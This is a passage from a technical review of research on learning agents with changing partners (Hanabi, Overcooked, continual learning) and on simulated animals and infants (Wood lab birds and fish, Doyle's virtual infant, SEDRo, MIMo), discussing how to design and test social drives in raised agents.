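The earliest of the main experiments on replaced partners used the card game Hanabi. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) introduced Lifelong Hanabi in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and use a limited number of hints to build ordered stacks together, for a top score of 25. Pairs develop private conventions about what a hint means, so a good player can do badly with a stranger. One kind of agent averaged 23.85 with a copy of itself but 7.70 with agents trained by the same method from different starting weights.

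Nekoei and colleagues first trained a pool of more than 100 agents. They then chose one as the learner and trained it with five others in turn, for a fixed amount each. The partners' weights stayed fixed throughout. During this training, they tested the learner with all five partners, both as it was and after a few learning updates with the partner being tested. At the end, they tested it with agents from the pool that it hadn't played with before.

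Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and forgetting is the learner's best earlier score with a partner minus its current one, averaged over earlier partners. On the harder set of partners, a learner with no protection against forgetting ended with an average score of 0.39 and forgetting of 0.60, which equals 15 points on the original 25-point scale. A version of EWC, the method that protects important weights, raised the average score to 0.55 and cut forgetting to 0.28. A learner that practised with all five partners during the same period reached an average score of 0.70.

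That last comparison bears directly on whether shuffled episodes can substitute for a lifetime of experiences in order. The learner would get on well with all five partners if they were mixed together, but mainly with the most recent one if it met them one after another.

The choice of optimizer affected forgetting as much as most of the remedies did. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent cut the unprotected learner's forgetting from 0.60 to 0.15, though the learner also adapted more slowly to each new partner and so had less to forget.

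The unprotected learner quickly recovered some of what it had forgotten. After a few updates with an old partner, its average rose from 0.39 to 0.52. An infant that seems to have forgotten its grandmother might likewise need only an afternoon with her to remember her, so a test of attachment should measure how fast the infant relearns as well as what it does in the first minute.

Training with a series of different partners improved play with unfamiliar ones. One learner that replayed old games scored about 8.2 with 20 unfamiliar agents before the series and 16.3 after it, while its score with a copy of itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9. The improvement was easily lost, however. The learner's scores with partners it had not yet met rose when it began training with a new partner, then fell as that training continued, possibly because it was adapting too closely to that partner's conventions.

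Nekoei and colleagues left the study of partner order for later work, so their results can't show whether the first partner has a special influence. They also tried letting the partners learn and reported that this was "extremely difficult for current methods".

### Cooks in a series of kitchens

Tristan Tomilin and colleagues built *MEAL* mainly on Overcooked, a game in which agents carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. In the main experiments, the kitchen changes and each of the two cooks has a partner who is learning at the same time. A generator produces new kitchens at three levels of difficulty. In the hardest kitchens, walls often divide the room, and the cooks may have to pass items across a counter.

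The agents trained for 100 million steps in each of 20 kitchens. A score of 1 matches the best possible pace of a single cook, and anything higher requires teamwork. Forgetting is the share of the team's score in an old kitchen that it later lost, with early losses counting more.

| Method | Score, easy kitchens | Forgetting, easy | Score, hard kitchens | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
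| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |

Online EWC lets the protection of old tasks fade with time. A-GEM checks each update against stored examples and removes the part that would hurt old tasks. PackNet gives every task its own share of the weights and then freezes them. With all the methods, the agents received a label for the kitchen they were in and had a separate output layer for each kitchen, an advantage that an infant would lack. Without the separate layers, scores for the three methods tested fell to about a third.

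The length of the series changed which method looked best. Over 10 easy kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and online EWC 1.55, with no real difference between them. Over 100 kitchens, EWC scored 0.23 and online EWC 1.45. EWC adds a new penalty after every task and never removes one, so the network eventually becomes too rigid to learn. This is the clearest case so far of results from a short run being misleading about a long one, and the cause was entirely in the learner.

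Larger teams also forgot more. In medium kitchens with online EWC, forgetting was 0.06 for two cooks, 0.10 for three, 0.82 for four and 0.69 for five. Tomilin and colleagues point out that each extra learner makes the environment less stable for the others and makes it harder to work out whose action earned the shared reward. A household with two parents and two siblings, all learning, might be much harder to simulate than an infant and one caregiver.

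### New roles and new cooks

One variant tests a change of role. The program makes one cook the chef, who can't pick up plates, and the other the waiter, who can't pick up onions, and it may swap these jobs in the next kitchen. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.68. Fixed jobs slow the work even without a swap, so the lower score is weak evidence about the effect of changing roles. But earlier training had helped ordinary cooks learn new kitchens faster, and it didn't help cooks with assigned jobs do so, since what a chef learns is of little use to a waiter. A child who has only received care may have a similar problem when a younger sibling needs it.

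Tomilin and colleagues tested replacement by training a single learner with eight partners in a row, for 100 million steps each, in four standard kitchens. Three of the partners came from a training method that rewards agents for working well with themselves and badly with others. The rest included a planner that cooks roughly as a person would, an agent that handles only onions, and one that stands still. In the kitchen examined most closely, every learner did well with each partner while training with it. Without protection against forgetting, the learner's skill with that partner collapsed almost as soon as the next one arrived. With online EWC, scores with the earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long afterwards, though retention weakened towards the end of the series.

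An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. *CooT* (2025) describes one that adjusts to its partner using a record of their recent games. When the experimenters swapped its partner for one with different preferences, the agent returned to its normal score within six episodes, and in 3.67 on average. But an agent has to learn to adapt like this beforehand, usually from many partners, so a newborn agent couldn't start with the skill unless its designers were willing to treat it as innate.

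The most useful finding for social drives is that a team can keep delivering soup, with almost no loss of score, after its cooks stop dividing the work as they once had. *MEAL* includes an index of how differently two cooks behave, which is 0 if they choose actions in the same proportions and 1 if they never choose the same action. In easy kitchens, teams with EWC lost about 1 percent of their old scores but 58 percent of this difference in behavior.

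The index is crude. It stays the same if two cooks trade jobs exactly. Two cooks can also behave very differently without cooking anything, which is how teams without protection kept all of their difference while losing 95 percent of their score. Still, a steady reward can hide a changed relationship. An infant might get its bedtime cuddle every night for a year while the caregiver gradually takes over all the work of arranging it. Researchers should therefore record who starts each contact and what the other does, as well as how much reward the drive provides.

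### How long a habit survives a learning partner

The experiments with frozen partners leave out partners that keep learning, the case that Nekoei and colleagues found so hard. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) treats this case mathematically. From one agent's point of view, its partners are part of the world, so the boundary between agent and world moves when they learn. Each agent can therefore face a continual learning problem even if the rules of the game are fixed. This is true even of an agent that has stopped learning, because its partners keep responding to its old habits in new ways.

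Malenfant then asks how long such a habit stays useful. Suppose that in 95 percent of the infant's successful attempts to get a cuddle, it looks at the caregiver before reaching for her. This share is the pattern's coverage. As she learns, other routes to a cuddle may open up and the coverage may fall, but it can't fall faster than a certain rate:

coverage now ≥ coverage at the start − (n × D) / p₀

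Here n is the number of steps in an attempt, D is the total change in the caregiver's policy so far, and p₀ is the infant's success rate at the start. The change from each update is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of her actions. Dividing by p₀ makes the bound weaker when success is rare, because a few new successes can then be a large share of the total.

If each update changes her policy by at most d, and the researchers will accept a fall in coverage of m, the pattern is safe for at least

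m × p₀ / (n × d)

updates, rounded down. Since d is proportional to the caregiver's learning rate, a caregiver who learns half as fast gives the infant's habit twice the guaranteed life.

The guaranteed period is short. Suppose the acceptable fall is from 95 to 80 percent, the success rate is 50 percent, and each attempt takes 10 steps. If each update can shift the caregiver's probabilities by 0.001, the pattern is guaranteed to last 7 updates. If each can shift them by 0.0001, it is guaranteed to last 75. With the smaller shift and attempts of 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.75, which rounds down to zero, so there is no guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, and a real habit could last far longer, or forever if the caregiver stopped changing. Malenfant also proves an upper limit of the same form, but only for a partner whose updates keep weakening the pattern on average.

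A pattern can also almost stop working while still appearing in every success. For example, all of the infant's cuddles might still begin with a look, even though looking now rarely leads to a cuddle. Coverage would stay at 100 percent because it counts only successes, so researchers would have to track the success rate separately.

In a simple two-player corridor, the time until the pattern dropped out was almost exactly inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate. This confirms the mathematics, but in an environment designed to fit it. The evidence from partners that learned by trial and error is weaker. Across eight pairings in a food-collecting game, falling coverage predicted failure with the old partner better than falling reward did, with a precision score of 0.971 against 0.743. But the measure Malenfant had registered in advance scored only 0.526. Malenfant switched to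 falling coverage afterwards, on the same pairings, and therefore calls the result exploratory.

### Partners who remember

Malenfant's main results assume that partners stay the same within an episode and carry no hidden memory from one to the next. A caregiver breaks both conditions. Her policy depends on her memory of the infant, m, as well as on the present state, and the infant's actions change that memory:

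b comes from π(b | s, m), and m′ depends on m, s, a and b

The infant can't see m, so two mornings that look identical to it may turn out differently because it bit her the day before one of them. Her habits now depend partly on how it behaves, so it can no longer treat them as something outside its influence. An average over her current habits still predicts the next day, but it leaves out the gradual benefit of being pleasant to live with.

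In Lifelong Hanabi and the eight-partner experiment, by contrast, a partner treats the learner the same way after a million games as it did in the first. Each partner also leaves after its allotted training and comes back only for tests, so the learner never has a reason to make up after a quarrel or wait for a partner to return.

The agents in these experiments also don't depend on their partners the way an infant depends on a caregiver. A card player with a bad partner loses some points, while an infant without a caregiver goes hungry. *MEAL* comes closest, in a variant that always separates the cooks so that neither can make soup alone. This lowered the score in hard kitchens from 1.13 to 0.82. But those cooks need each other equally, whereas a caregiver can feed herself. That inequality gives her power over the infant and gives the infant a reason to keep her attention.

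Most of these experiments also give everyone the same reward. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes shared rewards, and partners that follow simple rules or frozen policies, as the norm in research on unfamiliar teammates. A shared reward makes it impossible to test a drive such as sympathy. If both cooks get a reward when soup is served, an agent with no concern for its partner would hand over a plate as readily as a sympathetic one, because doing so also benefits itself.

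*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tests language models with partners who remember. Pairs of characters go through 40 scenes in a row, with private goals in each scene and a memory of all their earlier interactions. A character who has already given to charity may therefore be less willing to give again. The models tested, including GPT-4o, became less believable and met fewer of their goals as the scenes went on. Short summaries of past scenes helped, but the models still did much worse than people in scenes that depended on shared history.

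Those models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The design is more useful than the results because it links scenes through the partner's memory, so it could be used to simulate a caregiver who holds a grudge. Its characters would not work as infants, however, because they start with a written profile that states whether they are friends or family.

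### Keeping hold of the right person

In a lasting relationship, an agent has to keep recognising its partner as both of them change, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a short series of partners. In one of Byrnes's sketches, a gosling's brain trains a detector for "mother" during a few hours after hatching and then freezes it. A reader objected in the discussion that such a detector would degrade. Someone with a drive to care for "my child" has to keep recognising a child whose face, voice and size change. The parent's brain changes too, so the signals the detector receives for the same face may differ from year to year.

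Byrnes agreed that this was possible but wasn't sure that it happens. He suggested that brains may suffer less from it than artificial networks do, and that a goose might switch to another mechanism as it grows up. If the signals do change a lot, he doubted that the detector could correct itself, because it has no independent information about who the child is. It could learn from its own confident matches as if they were certain, which might keep it accurate or might slowly lead it to respond to noise.

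A small calculation shows both outcomes. One number represents the child's appearance and rises by 0.01 a day. The parent's detector stores a number and recognises anyone within 0.5 of it. If the stored number is frozen, the detector stops recognising the child after 50 days. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the child's number at each daily meeting, the gap stays at about 0.1 and the detector can recognise the child for life. But after six weeks apart the gap is 0.51, so the parent no longer recognises the child and the detector never updates on the child again. If a neighbour's child were within 0.5 of the stored number, the detector would update towards that child instead.

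Fur seals solve a natural version of the problem. Mathevon, Charrier and Aubin (2004), in *A memory like a female Fur Seal*, describe mothers on Amsterdam Island who leave for two or three weeks at a time to feed, then find their own pup among many others by its call, which changes as the pup grows. Just before weaning, the researchers played mothers recordings of their pups from every age. The mothers still answered the calls their pups had made as newborns, but ignored those of other pups. The original report, *Fur seal mothers memorize subsequent versions of developing pups’ calls*, suggests that this long memory is a by-product of learning the voice continuously.

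A designer could copy the seals by having the simulated parent store old versions of the child instead of overwriting a single one, and by using several cues. If the child's voice changes one month and its face the next, the parent can use the unchanged cue to confirm the child's identity, which supplies some of the independent check that Byrnes thought was missing. A seal mother's absences are short compared with the ten months of growth, so sending a simulated parent away for longer would be a harder test than the seals face.

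Changes inside the learner are harder to observe, but neuroscientists have recorded something similar in animals, called representational drift. The cells that respond to a familiar place or task can change over days or weeks while behaviour does not change. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that the form of the drift matters. If a few cells change abruptly while the rest stay the same, the rest still identify the child, and a simple rule can detect the few that no longer match and relearn them. If every cell shifts slightly, none stands out as wrong. The recordings they analysed did not fit a pattern of many small random steps.

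The detector may not always need to adapt. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, argue that much of the drift could come from cells becoming more or less excitable while their connections stay the same. In their model, a detector trained on a single day did badly on other days, but one trained across many days worked nearly as well as possible throughout. This counts against a detector that learns for a few hours and then freezes. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* summarises earlier theoretical work proposing that drift could be confined to activity patterns that the detector ignores.

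None of these studies concerns an artificial network in training, where gradient descent may change every weight at each step and resetting units could remove the detector's inputs altogether. A simulation does have one advantage over a seal colony, because its records identify every character. Researchers could log each day how strongly the detector responds to the right person and to everyone else. They shouldn't feed the recorded identities into the drive, because that would give the agent an infallible sense of identity, which no animal has. If an infant turned cold towards its caregiver in its third year, researchers could tell from the log whether it had stopped caring about her or stopped recognising her.

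## Artificial animals and infants raised in simulation

Card games and simulated kitchens test how a learner copes with changing partners, but they don't model growing up. A few laboratories have come closer to simulating childhood by putting newborn artificial animals into a world with companions and recording what they come to seek out. Most of this work comes from Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University. Its agents start with random weights and see through a head-mounted camera. Curiosity drives their learning, and they get no reward for company.

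Curiosity has an exact meaning in these experiments. In the commonest version, a network called the world model predicts what the agent will see next from what it sees now and what it is about to do. Another network chooses the actions, and most of its reward is the world model's error. For the laboratory's artificial birds, the formula was

reward = 0.1 × prediction error − cost of moving

so a bird earned most where it understood least. This is not a social drive, because a bouncing ball can satisfy it as well as a companion can.

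### Ten birds in a white room

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) raised ten of these birds together in an empty white room. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Each episode started the birds at random positions, facing random directions, but did not reset their weights. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.001 to zero over the million steps. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the birds for another 50 episodes.

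The grouping score is the average distance to the nearest neighbour divided by the distance expected for birds placed at random. A score of 1 means random spacing, and lower scores mean closer groups. The trained birds scored 0.22, while untrained birds making random moves scored about 0.85. The trained birds probably grouped because nothing else in the white room was as hard to predict as another bird.

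The result was weaker but still clear in a more natural world. Lee and colleagues fenced off part of a field with grass, trees and mountains in view, and trained one set of ten birds there together and another set alone, for 1,200 episodes each. When they tested each set as a group, the birds trained together scored 0.40, while those trained alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another. Birds with very weak curiosity didn't group even after growing up together.

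Curiosity and early company can therefore make an agent look sociable even if it has no social drive. If researchers give a curious infant a candidate social drive and it grows up to follow its caregiver everywhere, the drive may have contributed nothing. To find out, they would have to raise other infants with the curiosity but without the drive.

The resets probably helped the birds learn, because birds that have already huddled together get no practice at finding one another from across the room. The program scattered the group every 1,000 steps, which gave each bird 1,000 searches. Lee and colleagues did not raise a group without resets; such birds might stay together but be unable to find one another once separated.

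In other respects this reset was mild. Each bird met the same nine companions again, and the companions kept everything they had learned. The birds also chose each action from the current picture alone, so they had no memory of events to lose, and even in an unbroken run they could not have remembered how a companion had treated them.

### Why the learning has to stop

Lee and colleagues also raised each bird alone with one object that moved around the room. This setup imitated imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched bird learns whom to follow. They then gave each bird a choice between that object and another of a different colour or shape. The birds spent more time with the familiar one.

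The bird prefers the familiar object, even though curiosity ought to send it towards the new one. Lee and colleagues explain this by a learning window, a period after which learning stops. While the window is open, the moving object is the best source of surprise in a bare room, so the action network learns to approach things that look like it. Once the weights freeze, surprise can no longer change the bird's behaviour, and the bird keeps approaching those things out of habit. If learning continued, the world model would get better at predicting the old object, a new object would bring more reward, and the bird would move on to it.

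All five of their experiments tested the birds after the freeze, so I am inferring this from how the reward works, not from a measured comparison. I also expect the speed of the change to depend on the companion.

The birds in the white room drew closer together during training, while their curiosity was still active, perhaps because their companions were also learning and so stayed hard to predict. A caregiver with fixed habits would hold a simulated infant's curiosity for less time. Researchers could test whether the infant's attachment depends only on curiosity by having the caregiver repeat the same day for a month. If it does, the infant should start to wander off.

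A learning rate that falls in a straight line also preserves a particular part of childhood. Take an infant that keeps a single estimate of how pleasant its caregiver is, and let the learning rate fall from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 visits. By the same multiplication that gave the weight left on a starting value, a visit with k visits still to come has a weight of roughly

0.0001k × e^(−0.00005k²)

in the final opinion. This is largest at k = 100, so the 900th visit counts most. The last 300 visits supply about 99 percent of the opinion, and the first hundred supply practically nothing. The calculation is exact enough for one estimate but only suggestive for a network. It implies that a window of this shape fixes whatever the infant thinks as the window closes, and that first impressions may already have gone by then. A designer who wants the first days to matter most would have to close the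 window within days.

### Chicks and their digital twins

Raising machines and animals in the same surroundings lets researchers compare them directly. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on an experiment by Wood, who hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chick could choose between the screens. Pak and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber, a "digital twin", and raised 312 machines in it, with three kinds of curiosity and four versions of the object's appearance.

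Every chick imprinted, but only 37 percent of the machines did. When the other screen was blank, the chicks spent an average of 88 percent of their time by the familiar object, and the machines spent 59 percent, with 50 percent expected by chance.

The harder test showed the familiar object from new angles beside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. In this test, 87 percent of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5 percent of the machines. Another 21 percent of the machines reliably chose the wrong object. The unfamiliar object was shown from the angle used in training, so it often looked more like the training images than the familiar object did. A simulated infant with this fault might ignore its caregiver when she turned sideways and run to a stranger who faced it, and an observer could mistake that for a lack of attachment.

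In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, networks trained on the kind of images a chick sees did learn to recognise objects from new angles, so the 5 percent is not a limit on what networks can learn from so little. One type used time as its teaching signal, which works because images seen in close succession usually show the same thing. The images were therefore good enough, and the earlier machines probably fell short because of how they learned from them. Like *Computational origins of shape perception*, which draws on another of Wood's chick experiments, this newer work covers how a newborn sees but not whom it seeks out.

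Pak and colleagues froze the machines' weights before testing to imitate the end of the chicks' critical period, a strict form of sensitive period. By their account, a chick stops learning about its imprinted object after the first few days. But the imitation is rough, because freezing the weights stops all of a machine's learning.

Wood suggested a less drastic approach on the podcast Brain Inspired. He said that critical periods are almost unknown in AI, and that it may be important to learn one thing, shut that learning down, and build the next stage on what was learned. A designer could do this by freezing only the part of the network that identifies the caregiver. The infant would then keep its attachment while it learned to walk and talk, but its frozen detector, like that of Byrnes's gosling, may stop matching a mother who changes.

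### Fish compared day by day

The laboratory's work on fish tests the animals throughout development, not only at the end. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, raised 20 artificial fish together in a virtual tank. They saved the fish's network weights every 100,000 steps, giving 20 checkpoints that each stood for one day. They then compared the fish at these checkpoints with 20 days of data from an earlier study of young zebrafish. The artificial fish did not learn during the tests.

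The zebrafish study had summed up social attraction in one number, p, the share of time a fish spends responding to others. If there are N₁ fish on one side and N₂ on the other, the chance of turning towards the first side is

p × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

When all the other fish are on one side, a fish with p = 0 turns towards them half the time, and a fish with p = 0.54 does so 77 percent of the time. In real fish, p rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. McGraw and colleagues tried four kinds of curiosity in their artificial fish. With each kind, p rose through the early and middle parts of training and ended at or above the level of real adults.

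The paper reports one case where the artificial fish did not match the zebrafish. According to the formula, a fish should respond equally to one fish and to three if the other side is empty. The zebrafish did, but the artificial fish turned towards three fish more often than towards one.

The resemblance between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison fixes the order of events but not their pace. There is no independent basis for treating 100,000 steps as a day. The learning rate also fell steadily towards zero, which would flatten the end of almost any learning curve, so the levelling-off in "adulthood" may come from the schedule. A run with a constant learning rate would show how much of the levelling-off is due to the schedule.

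In a further experiment, McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another, froze their network weights, and let each fish choose between an orange and a blue shoal. Most spent nearly all their time with the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish raised in a similar way spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar colour. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

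McGraw and colleagues suspect that the artificial fish were so strongly social because they had no other drives, while a real fish also gets hungry and cold. If so, a candidate social drive will look stronger when it is the infant's only reward than when it competes with hunger, tiredness and fear. A test that leaves those out could pass a social drive too weak to ever override hunger.

Artificial fish raised in identical conditions also turned out differently. In a smaller study, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), eight fish spent an average of 85.9 percent of their time with their own group. Five spent over 90 percent, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 percent. Each fish had its own random starting weights and its own experiences, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. Researchers could separate them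 by giving several infants the same starting weights and letting only their experiences differ. Whichever caused the variation, raising one simulated infant would provide little evidence about the effects of a drive, because another infant with the same drive might develop differently.

McGraw and colleagues conclude from the 2024 results that evolution need not have supplied any special machinery for social behaviour, because general learning and curiosity are enough. They add that they have shown these to be sufficient, not necessary. However, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, found that the laboratory's newborn chicks keep the idea that hidden objects still exist even when their experience contradicts it. A learner shaped only by its experience should have given it up. Object permanence isn't a social motive,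 but the result makes it risky to assume that animals acquire abilities in the same way a general learner can.

### An infant and its caregiver

The experiment most like the small house with an infant and a caregiver comes from Stanford University. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a virtual infant in a closed room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The infant can turn, move about and swing its arms. The caregiver waits for it to point, which means facing something with one arm straight out for five steps. If it points at her, she plays hide and seek. If it points at the pink ball, she rolls that ball to it, and if it points at the green ball, she throws that ball around the room. If it never points, she stands and watches until the episode ends.

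Doyle and colleagues first compared several kinds of curiosity, with three infants for each kind and 20 million steps per infant. One kind rewards surprise, as in the birds. A second rewards uncertainty, measured by how much the predictions of ten networks disagree, and a third rewards novelty. Two more reward learning progress, which is how much the infant's world model has improved over an older version. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game.

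| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Surprise | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Uncertainty | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Progress since a fixed number of steps ago | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Progress over a running average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Infants with no social drive got their caregiver to play in about nine episodes out of ten. Those driven by surprise pointed at the pink ball, received it, and then spent most of their time knocking it back and forth between their own arms, because its bouncing stayed hard to predict. They would have seemed quite sociable if judged only by how often they called on their caregiver.

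In the second experiment, Doyle and colleagues used the uncertainty reward and varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing. Each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 5,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. At the start of each episode, the program randomly set whether she would respond during that episode, with a probability fixed for the whole run at 1, 5, 20, 80, 95 or 99 percent. An infant at the 1 percent setting therefore had a responsive caregiver in only about 50 episodes.

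Infants with attentive caregivers became better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in difficult scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in scenes where the caregiver was unresponsive. Infants with inattentive caregivers mostly explored their own bodies. The pattern appeared in the first half of training and continued in the second.

These infants could learn how responsive their caregiver was on average, but not that her responsiveness could change over time or depend on their own behaviour. The simulation drew her responsiveness for each episode independently of earlier draws and of anything the infant had done. An infant that had ignored her was as likely to find her attentive in the next episode as one that had played with her. It therefore had no reason to try to regain her attention, and could not learn that persistence can help when a caregiver is temporarily less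 responsive.

The program also cleared the infant's short-term memory and its beliefs about where things were at every episode boundary, so making the draws depend on one another would not have been enough. For example, two caregivers might each respond on half of all days, one deciding by coin toss every morning and the other doing the same as the day before nine days out of ten. An infant with a memory could predict the second caregiver correctly 90 percent of the time. An infant with no memory of the previous day could tell the two apart only by how each acts once the day has begun.

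Because the probability never changed within a run, the experiment also can't show whether early neglect has lasting effects. Testing this would require switching some infants from 1 percent to 99 percent halfway through, and others from 99 to 1.

The table compares the length of these lives and what interrupted them.

| Learner | Steps in training | Steps per episode | Reset at each episode | Learning during tests |
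|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in a white room | 1 million | 1,000 | Positions and directions | None |
| Birds in a field | 1.2 million | 1,000 | Positions and directions | None |
| Machines compared with chicks | 1 million | 1,000 | Position and direction | None |
| Fish, 2023 | 1 million | 1,000 | Back to the centre, random direction | None |
| Fish, 2024, group of 20 | 2 million | 1,000 | Positions and directions | None |
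| Infant, kinds of curiosity | 20 million | 2,000 | Whole room and short-term memory | None, on saved world models |
| Infant, attentiveness | 10 million | 2,000 | Whole room and short-term memory | None, on saved world models |

An episode in the infant's room lasted 200 simulated seconds. The infant's actions could affect it for longer than that only through what it learned.

### Worlds built around stages

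None of these learners grew. Two other projects have built worlds and bodies that change with age, but have done much less work on learning.

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Texas at Arlington, covers development from the womb to 12 months after birth and divides it into stages. The fetus can't see. For the first three months after birth, the baby sees only nearby things clearly and can't move around. It then sits, handles objects and crawls, and finally has the strength to walk. Its muscles get stronger throughout, so a command that only twitches a leg in one stage may lift the body in a later one.

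SEDRo provides no rewards. It reports how much food is in the baby's stomach and leaves the agent to turn that number into something pleasant or unpleasant. This makes it well suited to testing innate drives, because a researcher could change the drive without changing the rest of the world.

*Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020) describes the simulated mother. She feeds the baby at set times and whenever it cries, shows it toys, and names them in short words, which reach the baby one letter at a time. Her movements come from recordings of actors. The designers stop at 12 months partly because she can't hold a conversation, and they argue that most talk before that age goes in one direction anyway. Both papers describe work in progress, and neither reports a trained agent.

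MIMo, a virtual infant developed mainly in Frankfurt, has a more detailed body. The original version was modelled on an 18-month-old. López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, extended it to every age from birth to 24 months. They fitted each body measurement x months after birth to a curve of the form

size = a log(x + b) + c

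which rises quickly at first and then slows. Weight and strength follow from the volume of each body part. Eyesight also sharpens with age, because the program filters out details finer than a real infant of that age could see.

The program can simulate nerve delays by holding back MIMo's sensory signals and motor commands, but the user sets the delay, and it does not change with age. López and colleagues trained MIMo to reach for a target with sensory delays of 0, 50 and 200 milliseconds. MIMo learned the task in all three cases, though longer delays made learning slower and its movements less steady.

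In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) added an adult caregiver to MIMo, a simulated infant that previously had no companion. They recorded eight clips, each up to 40 seconds long, of an actor holding, swaying and stroking a newborn-sized doll, and replayed her movements on the simulated adult. The infant is limp and does not learn. Its skin has thousands of touch sensors, and the program labels each contact as coming from the infant itself, the caregiver or the surroundings.

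Those labels could serve as a crude cue for a drive that makes being held pleasant. A designer would have to use them carefully, because with perfect labels the infant would know that a person was touching it even when it could not tell from its own senses. The replays also provide evidence that growth alone changes an upbringing. When Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the same movements on a two-month-old's body, the caregiver touched the trunk more and, in several holds, the legs less, because the larger infant no longer nestled in her arms.

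A recording can't respond, however, so an infant that squirmed or reached for the caregiver's face would get the same hug. Vaculinova and Hoffmann name pairs that react to each other as a goal for later work, and a drive such as Approval Reward could not be tested until such pairs exist.

### One learner for each age

The closest thing to a study of growing up in MIMo's body is *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (Philipp, López and Triesch, 2026), which used separate learners for bodies aged 1, 3, 6 and 9 months. Each learner practised rolling from back to front in one body for a million steps, or just under three hours, in episodes of at most five seconds. The experimenters then stopped its learning and tested it.

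Learners with older bodies succeeded more often and rolled faster. To find out why, Philipp and colleagues tested the trained learners with mismatched bodies, such as a nine-month-old's size with a one-month-old's strength. Strength mattered much more than size. Few learners with a one-month-old's strength succeeded at any size, and size made little difference for those with the strength of a six- or nine-month-old.

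Every trained infant rolled only to the left or only to the right, although the reward favoured neither side. Philipp and colleagues expected this because they used PPO, an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps and so tends to stay with whatever worked first. If a single learner kept its weights as its body grew, a chance preference from its first hours could last into walking age, which can't happen with a fresh learner for each age. A social habit, such as always turning to one parent for comfort, could persist in the same way.

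No published study seems to have taken one learner through all the ages that SEDRo or MIMo offers. Philipp and colleagues plan to let MIMo grow during training. The physics program reads MIMo's measurements when it builds the world, so growth would reset the world unless the designer made sure that each change of size preserved the caregiver, the toys and the infant's memory. Frequent small changes would also be safer than a new body every three months, given what Liu and Mou found about gradual change.

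### Clock, body or competence

A designer also has to decide what moves the infant from one stage to the next. The simplest choice is elapsed time. The learning window of Wood's birds closes after a fixed number of steps, and the mother in SEDRo follows a timetable for many of her activities. Using elapsed time gives every infant the same amount of each experience, which makes it easy to compare infants with different drives.

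It also doesn't account for whether the infant is ready. Suppose one infant needs 200,000 steps to learn to recognise its caregiver and another needs 600,000, and the window for attachment closes at 500,000. The slower infant's preferences freeze before it can recognise her, so it may grow up cold for a reason unrelated to its drive.

A growing body limits what an infant can experience, without anyone having to plan a curriculum. An infant that can't yet crawl depends on others to bring it things, and once it can crawl it starts to encounter stairs and pets and to be told "no". In MIMo, though, the body depends only on the infant's age, so growth also follows a fixed schedule, and a neglected infant gets as big and strong as a well-fed one. A designer could make growth depend on food, so that a caregiver's treatment of the infant would affect when it learned to walk.

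The last option is to wait until the infant has mastered one stage before starting the next. SEDRo supports this with simulated versions of tests from child psychology, such as one that checks whether a baby sees a rod moving behind a box as one object or two. Pothula and colleagues suggest that if an agent misses a milestone, researchers could replay the experiences it needs. In the attachment example, both infants would recognise their caregiver before the window closed, but the slower one would have spent three times as long with her.

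That difference matters when researchers compare drives. An infant that enjoys company may watch people more, pass its tests sooner and reach the next stage younger. Its adult character would then reflect both the drive and the faster childhood. Moving infants to the next stage by a clock gives them equal time but may leave them with different skills, while using a competence test keeps their skills similar but makes their time unequal. Researchers could run both, and trust a difference between two drives more if it appeared under both methods.

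An infant that never passes its competence test would stay an infant for the rest of the run, so the designer would need to set an age at which it moves on regardless. The infant could also learn from the tests themselves unless the experimenters gave them to a copy of it.

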